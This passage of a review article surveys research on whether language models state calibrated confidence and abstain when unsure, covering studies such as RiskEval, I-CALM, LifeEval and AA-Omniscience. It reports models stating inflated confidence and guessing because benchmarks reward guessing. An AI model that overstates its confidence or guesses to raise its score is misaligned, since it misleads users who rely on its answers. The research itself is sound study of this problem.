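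K = (a − g) / (1 − g)

ceiling = K / a + ½ · (1 − K) · g / a

The first term is the share of correct answers that came from knowledge rather than guessing, which an ideal signal ranks above every wrong answer. The second covers lucky guesses, which count as half because no signal can separate them from unlucky ones. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. This gives K = 0.18 and a ceiling of about 0.73. The model's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605, which is weak, but less so when compared with this ceiling than with a perfect score of 1.

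## Can a model simply state how confident it is?

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. The model writes a number or a phrase such as "highly likely" next to its answer. This works in any chat interface and needs neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling. However, the model generates the estimate the same way it generates other text, so "90%" may reflect how people write about confidence more than the chance that the answer is correct.

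### Ways of asking

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the confidence scores that chat models write are more reliable than the models' probabilities, which training with human feedback can distort. It compared several prompts on five models trained this way: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat.

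With the simplest prompt, the model gave its best guess and the probability that it was correct in one reply. In a two-turn version, it gave the guess first and the probability in the next turn. With another prompt, it gave two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counted as the answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might reply Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3, Melbourne 0.05 and Perth 0.02. The idea of asking for several guesses comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before they commit to an answer.

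The last type of prompt had the model choose a phrase from a list ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted these phrases to probabilities in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people assigned probabilities to such phrases. The other used the model's graded answers, so if the model was right 80% of the time when it wrote "Likely", "Likely" counted as 0.8.

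For comparison, the researchers also sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. They tested these methods on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The table shows the results for gpt-3.5-turbo. "Area" is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, and higher is better.

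| Source of confidence (gpt-3.5-turbo) | TriviaQA: ECE | SciQ: ECE | TruthfulQA: ECE | TriviaQA: area | SciQ: area | TruthfulQA: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| One guess, one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
| One guess, two turns | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.483 |
| Four guesses, one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 0.763 | 0.455 |
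| Phrase, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.503 |
| Phrase, values from graded answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.878 | 0.674 | 0.492 |

Asking for four guesses cut the ECE by more than half on all three sets. On SciQ, almost all of the improvement came from the extra guesses, since a single guess with a probability had an ECE of 0.234, hardly better than sampling. (The paper's definition of ECE leaves open whether the gaps are squared.)

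The ranking of answers improved far less. With four guesses, the area rose by 0.011 to 0.037, and part of that gain may come from more accurate answers, which also increase the area. Temperature scaling removes much of the difference in calibration. After scaling, the Brier score on TriviaQA was 0.144 with four guesses and 0.142 with sampling.

GPT-4's ECE fell by similar amounts, but the method worked less well for other models. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, four guesses lowered the ECE on every set but also lowered the area, from 0.865 to 0.816 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ. Claude 1's ECE on TriviaQA stayed the same, and its area fell on all three sets. Sampling would have been a better way to decide which of these two models' answers to withhold on most of the sets.

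### Low calibration error without discrimination

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to give answers and state their confidence on eight tasks, including arithmetic, law, ethics and common sense. Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers think this pattern may imitate how people express confidence. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC was only 0.627 and its average ECE was 0.18. GPT-3 had an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than chance, and an ECE of 0.52.

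Both findings can be true because they mostly concern different measures. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence often had a lower ECE than the share of samples, but a lower ECE doesn't require better discrimination. The clearest example is GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Xiong and colleagues told it to reason step by step, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because identical confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Without that instruction, GPT-4 was much less accurate and its ECE was 0.310, but its AUROC was 0.81.

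The tasks also differed. Trivia and science questions mostly test recall, whereas a model that answers an arithmetic problem immediately has little basis for judging its answer. Where the two papers overlap, they agree fairly well. With GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues got an average ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.652 by asking for several guesses, both better than the 0.250 and 0.564 they got by asking for step-by-step reasoning. Using agreement among five samples gave an AUROC of 0.730.

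*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in models' stated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

The models in these early tests were not specifically trained to reason at length, as most current models are. Tian and colleagues found that asking gpt-3.5-turbo for a step-by-step explanation did not noticeably improve its calibration. Results are more encouraging for models trained to reason.

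Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared the ordinary versions of four open models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with six versions that reason at length. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning version had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The paper's tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a copying error. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 of 30.

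Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% compared with 64%). Yet its ECE was lower (0.209 compared with 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 compared with 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues looked at when the improvement arises by cutting the reasoning off at eleven points, from start to end, and asking for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the reasoning went on, even though the share of correct answers changed little. The ordinary models' confidence showed no steady improvement, and in some it became less accurate, which fits the earlier result for gpt-3.5-turbo.

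They then removed parts of the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and asked it again:

| Reasoning given to R1-Distill-Qwen (TriviaQA) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part that discusses confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
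| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicit thinking about confidence had little effect. Removing the passages where the model considers other answers or goes back on an earlier step hurt calibration most. Without the hedging phrases, the model became overconfident and gave almost only two confidence levels, 65% and 95%, but these separated right from wrong answers better than before. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

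Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily improve confidence estimates further. When Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not consistently improve. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, while the ECE rose much more. This may be because reasoning can rarely supply a fact that the model lacks, but can make it more confident in a guess. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 points and Claude's by 2.

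Mei and colleagues also gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before stating how confident it was. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that the overconfidence of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements about climate science grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. However, the task was to predict how confident experts are in each statement, and a model could do this badly and still be able to judge its own answers.

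### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their main analyses and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six, which they call chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

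The models answered true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ), logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. On the multiple-choice sets, they gave a probability for every option. In a fifth task, HaluEval, they rated ready-made answers that the prompt presented as their own, about half of which were deliberately false. The sixth task was a new test called LifeEval.

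Across all the sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but this average combines overconfidence in some cases with underconfidence in others. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles with an average confidence of 86%, and answered 93% of the reading questions correctly with an average confidence of 79%. The reasoning model o3 solved 97% of the same logic puzzles with an average confidence of 82%. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty and easy questions produce underconfidence.

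One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A change in difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only to the extent that the model detects it. If accuracy drops from 95% on easy questions to 40% on hard ones, while confidence drops only from 85% to 75%, the model is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

Ordinary tests can't easily isolate this effect because hard tests usually also differ from easy ones in subject and format. LifeEval varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks for the person's age at death. The model gives its guess and the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, it might guess 78 for an American man who has reached 25 and state a 35% probability of being within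 five years.

The researchers scored each guess with life tables from the US Social Security Administration, which give the probability q(i) that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, a guess k and a margin r, the true probability of success is

p = Σ S(i) · q(i), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) · (1 − q(a + 1)) · … · (1 − q(i − 1))

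S(i) is the probability of surviving from age a to age i. If the tables imply that 30% of men who reach 25 die between 73 and 83, the guess of 78 scores 0.30, and a stated confidence of 0.35 is 5 percentage points too high. The score doesn't depend on when any particular person dies. The difficulty is also apparent from the question, because a guess is less likely to be within one year of the age at death than within 20.

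Even so, confidence changed too little. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The best possible guesses would have scored 56.8% on average over all questions, and every model except the smaller Llama came within four points of that. The models therefore differed mainly in how well they judged their guesses:

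| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Share of confidences in multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Difficulty here is 100% minus the best achievable probability. If a model makes good guesses but states the same confidence for every question, its overconfidence rises by one point for each point of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this, with a rise of 0.996 points per point of difficulty and an average confidence of 80%.

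Some models may have memorized the public life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about as many from DeepSeek-R1, but in only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorization can't fully explain the reasoning models' advantage. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues excluded responses with such signs.

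The comparison of reasoning and chat models is less controlled than the one by Yoon and colleagues, because the two groups also differ in size, age and maker. The advantage also did not hold everywhere. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ready-made answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were correct, and its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of the 11 models. The results for the logic puzzles rest on 86 of 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable format. They also dropped 54 responses containing hedges such as "maybe", although some of these may have been sensible expressions of doubt.

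### What newer models state

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 private questions with four options each. They cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

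Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than calibrated guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Extra reasoning again had an uneven effect. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort.

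On the unknowable questions, the best models usually stated about 25% confidence and were slightly underconfident, whereas the hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence. Models therefore seem able to lower their confidence when a question is recognizably beyond them, but this finding does not extend to difficult questions that look answerable.

Open research problems are an extreme case of overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7% across the 87 problems in the final set, but it resolved 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by stating 10.3% for every problem. It did tend to give higher probabilities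 to the problems it went on to resolve. The selection exaggerates the overconfidence, because choosing problems the model rated highly favours those it overrated.

Leading models also differ in calibration on more ordinary questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time when answering questions from supplied evidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence values and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, but mildly overconfident when it was buried.

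### Combining and correcting stated confidence

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, treat the stated confidence as one noisy measurement and test whether a second signal improves it. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and recorded the confidence each model wrote with its answer. In a separate call, the model also estimated the probability that this answer was true. They then sampled three more answers and averaged the stated confidence with the share of these that matched the first answer. For example, if the stated confidence was 0.9 and one of the three samples matched, the combined score would be (0.9 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.62.

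| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: Brier score | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Probability stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.040 | 0.926 | 0.069 |

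Stated confidence had a much higher AUROC than agreement, the reverse of what Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. One reason may be that agreement with three samples can take only four values, which produces many ties. Another may be that the models sometimes repeated their errors. All three samples matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Averaging the two signals seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable with so few errors.

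An earlier attempt to combine signals also had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues weighted each of GPT-4's sampled answers by its stated confidence. This raised the AUROC on five of six tasks compared with using agreement alone, but lowered it from 0.844 to 0.410 on GSM8K, so the average did not change.

The wording of the request also adds noise to the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with two equivalent prompts, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The wording alone moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

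Errors in a test can make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that automatic scoring had marked seven correct answers as wrong, for example because a model wrote "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". Correcting these and removing one disputed question raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%, and both models appeared much better calibrated.

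With some graded answers, one can also correct the stated confidences directly. Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature on a fifth of their questions, which cut the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo's single guesses on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. But the hard-easy effect limits how well such a correction works on other questions. GPT-4o was underconfident on the SAT reading questions, so a temperature fitted to its answers there would raise its confidence on the logic puzzles, where it was already far too confident.

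## Do models decline to answer when they are unsure?

A confidence estimate prevents errors only if it is used to decide when to answer. A program can discard answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, but in an ordinary conversation the model has to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". Whether it chooses well depends on how well its confidence predicts correctness, whether it uses that confidence, and how much confidence it requires before it answers.

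### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. The typical benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

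Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. If the score is the number of correct answers, Model B scores 70 and Model A scores 60, so a developer who goes by the score will prefer Model B despite its 30 wrong answers.

Grading explains why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining. Their proof uses a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They show that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly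 once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid this bound but predict its training text very poorly.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues think this won't happen while the benchmarks that developers care most about penalize abstaining, and that adding a few specialized tests of hallucination (confident false statements) won't change the incentive to guess. They argue this from incentives and don't measure how much less models would guess under different grading. Training with penalties for errors tests the idea more directly.

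### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose to keep the existing benchmarks but deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model so in each question. The instructions would ask for an answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, and would explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs 3. The penalty follows from the threshold t:

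penalty = t / (1 − t)

This is the earlier rule for when to answer, solved for the penalty. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. At 90% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. It falls to 0 at 75% confidence and −0.6 at 60%. With this penalty, Model A still scores 60, while Model B drops to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

Stating the threshold makes clear how cautious the model should be. Testers can then check, without needing the model to state its confidence, whether at least 75% of the answers it gives are correct at a threshold of 0.75, and whether it answers fewer questions when the threshold rises to 0.9.

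### Larger penalties barely change behavior

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to such penalties without further training. In their framework, RiskEval, the prompt specifies that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a given number of points, up to 100. It doesn't include a confidence threshold for answering, so the model has to infer one. The correct threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100.

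Ten models were tested, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K, the hardest part of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by experts. A model should state the same confidence at every penalty, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but it should abstain more often as the penalty grows. The models' stated confidence stayed the same, but their abstention rate barely changed, and they kept answering almost every question.

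The table shows four of the models on HLE at penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divide the average points per question by 1 plus the penalty, which makes scores at different penalties comparable. The last column shows what a program would have scored by applying the right threshold to the model's stated confidence.

| Model (HLE, penalty of 10 or more) | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the program's decisions |
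|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The program did much better than all ten models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their uncertainty but don't use the estimate when deciding whether to answer. On HLE, every score in the last column is below 0, the score for declining every question. Stated confidence was also far too high, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85, so the models would have lost points even if they had followed it perfectly. The share of decisions that fit the stated confidence makes overconfident models look better. Qwen3-Next probably did best in the table on this measure because a stated confidence of 94% often justifies answering.

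The models' confidence was more useful on GPQA, where the program raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32, averaged over all penalties. A second version of the prompt instructed the models to abstain if their confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference.

### Paying the model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, tells it how responses are scored, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. A model that maximizes its expected points should then answer when its confidence exceeds 0.7.

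To test whether the model withheld correct or wrong answers, the researchers asked again whenever it abstained and required it to give its best guess. They subtracted the share of correct answers that it had withheld from the share of wrong answers that it had withheld. The result is 1 for perfect selection and 0 for abstaining at random.

The I-CALM paper compared its prompt with a plain question, with a prompt that allows the model to say "I don't know", and with a program that keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence until it matches I-CALM's coverage. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

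| Method (PopQA) | GPT-5 mini: coverage | GPT-5 mini: risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: coverage | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: risk | Llama 3 8B: coverage | Llama 3 8B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.97 | 0.533 | 1.00 | 0.444 | 0.96 | 0.683 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.29 | 0.220 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 0.002 | 0.121 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.323 | 0.71 | 0.330 | 0.45 | 0.571 |
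| I-CALM | 0.56 | 0.355 | 0.71 | 0.322 | 0.45 | 0.515 |

Simply permitting models to abstain had unpredictable effects. Gemini answered 70% of the questions and Llama only 0.2%. I-CALM gave usable coverage with all three models, and its selection score was on average 28.7% better than that of the simple threshold. The score was 78% better for Llama and 16% better for Gemini, but 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

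With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini had a coverage of 0.56 and a risk of 0.36. Removing only the payoffs raised coverage to 0.76 and risk to 0.43, while removing only the principles raised them to 0.68 and 0.42. Removing only the request for confidence lowered coverage to 0.25, and the model withheld many correct answers. Across five models and three sets of questions, the full prompt had the best selection score in 14 of 15 cases.

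Results with extreme payoffs suggest that GPT-5 mini doesn't calculate its expected points. With the ordinary payoffs and no principles, it withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 left this share almost unchanged at 47%, although the model should then have answered only when its confidence was above 99%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share to 78%. With that reward, the model would have earned the most by never answering, but it still gave 68% of the answers it had right. It seems to use the stated reward as a cue for how often to abstain.

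### Does internal confidence control abstention?

Neither experiment shows what happens inside a model when it abstains. The model might react to surface features of a question, such as an obscure topic, without using an estimate of its own accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such an estimate, in four phases on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test.

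In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options for each of 1,000 questions. The probability of the chosen option, calibrated by temperature scaling, served as the measure of confidence. The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and tested whether confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second.

GPT-4o abstained more often when it was less confident. When confidence was 0.1 higher, the model was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and at a confidence of about 0.77 it abstained half the time. Confidence was the best predictor tested, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search system could find relevant text. But it left much of the behavior unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

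GPT-4o was also poor at choosing which questions to decline. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. Abstaining removed about 63% of its errors but also more than half of its correct answers, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. A model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain can still decide badly if its threshold is too high or its confidence is too inaccurate.

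The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention by changing Gemma's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents confidence. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this direction while the model processed 500 other questions. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, 66.5% when they strongly reduced confidence, and 7.0% when they strongly increased it. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to changes in the probabilities of the options and 26% to a change in how the model turns those probabilities into a decision.

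This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but less clear evidence that it represents confidence alone. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain, so the direction may partly encode the inclination to abstain. They chose this definition to capture confidence as the model uses it when it can abstain.

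In the fourth phase, the models were prompted to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, and GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on the threshold and its earlier confidence. But GPT-4o did not apply the rule exactly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it abstained half the time, although it should always have answered.

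In all four models, the confidence a model stated in a separate reply also helped to predict whether it abstained, even after the researchers controlled for the probability of its answer. This was surprising because stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Models may therefore base abstention partly on a self-assessment that is not very accurate.

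### Why the three studies seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues found that models hardly adapt their abstention to the stakes, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found that models abstain according to their confidence and follow an instructed threshold. These results are compatible if models tend to abstain when their confidence is low but can't work out the right threshold from a penalty. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, RiskEval, gave models the penalty but not the threshold, while the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment stated the threshold as a percentage. This difference favors the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state both the penalty and the threshold.

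I-CALM's results fit this explanation too. I-CALM also found almost no response to a larger penalty, and most of its improvement came from other parts of the prompt. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, which abstained far more readily in I-CALM, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast.

Prompt wording probably matters a lot. RiskEval asked for the model's "best answer" and its confidence, which encourages an answer, and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. Kumaran and colleagues offered abstention as a numbered option, warned that some questions might have no correct answer (all had one), and added that "it's better to be safe than sorry". With their original fourth-phase prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

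They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Their conclusion therefore applies to models that abstain often enough to study, whereas RiskEval included models that almost never abstain.

The tasks also differ. I-CALM and the causal study used short factual questions, where a model's confidence can often indicate whether it will get a name or date right. HLE contains difficult problems on which models are badly overconfident, which makes them less likely to abstain when they are wrong. But RiskEval found the same rigidity on easier tests, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet separated these influences by testing the same models on the same questions with a hidden threshold, a stated threshold and a reward for abstaining.

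### Questions that have no answer

A model should also abstain when a question can't be answered as written, for example because it omits the speed needed to calculate a journey time or assumes an event that never happened. Confidence in a particular answer is a poor basis for abstaining in these cases, because the model must first detect the flaw in the question.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* to test whether models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions that have unknown answers, lack necessary details, rest on false premises, are a matter of opinion or depend on outdated information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such models receive the most training. A careful system prompt helped but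 didn't solve the problem.

The result contrasts with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves stated confidence, but their questions all had answers. A model that has learned to keep working until it reaches a solution may be better at judging that solution but worse at noticing when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its figures may not describe current models.

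### What current models do

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now runs on most new models. The original version has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being correct is above a threshold of 0.5. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above 0, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

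The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer. It differs from risk, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20 / 40 = 50%, but its risk is 20 / 80 = 25%.

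Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on it, with a score of 67 and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57% (between 51% and 63%, given the rounding). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

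Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because the new one leaves out questions that had become too easy or were public (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But results from the old version show the same contrast in more detail. In the table, the results for Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The share of wrong answers, the risk, the score with a 3-point penalty and Fable's score with a 1-point penalty follow from the first two rows. The risk leaves out partially correct answers.

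| Original AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% | 73% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 8% | 19% | 24% |
| Risk | 13% | 23% | 26% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 28 | 6 | −4 |

The three models are nearly tied under the test's own scoring. Fable 5.1 does best if there is no penalty for errors, but Gemini 4 Argon is far ahead if the penalty is 3 points per error. Which model is most reliable therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

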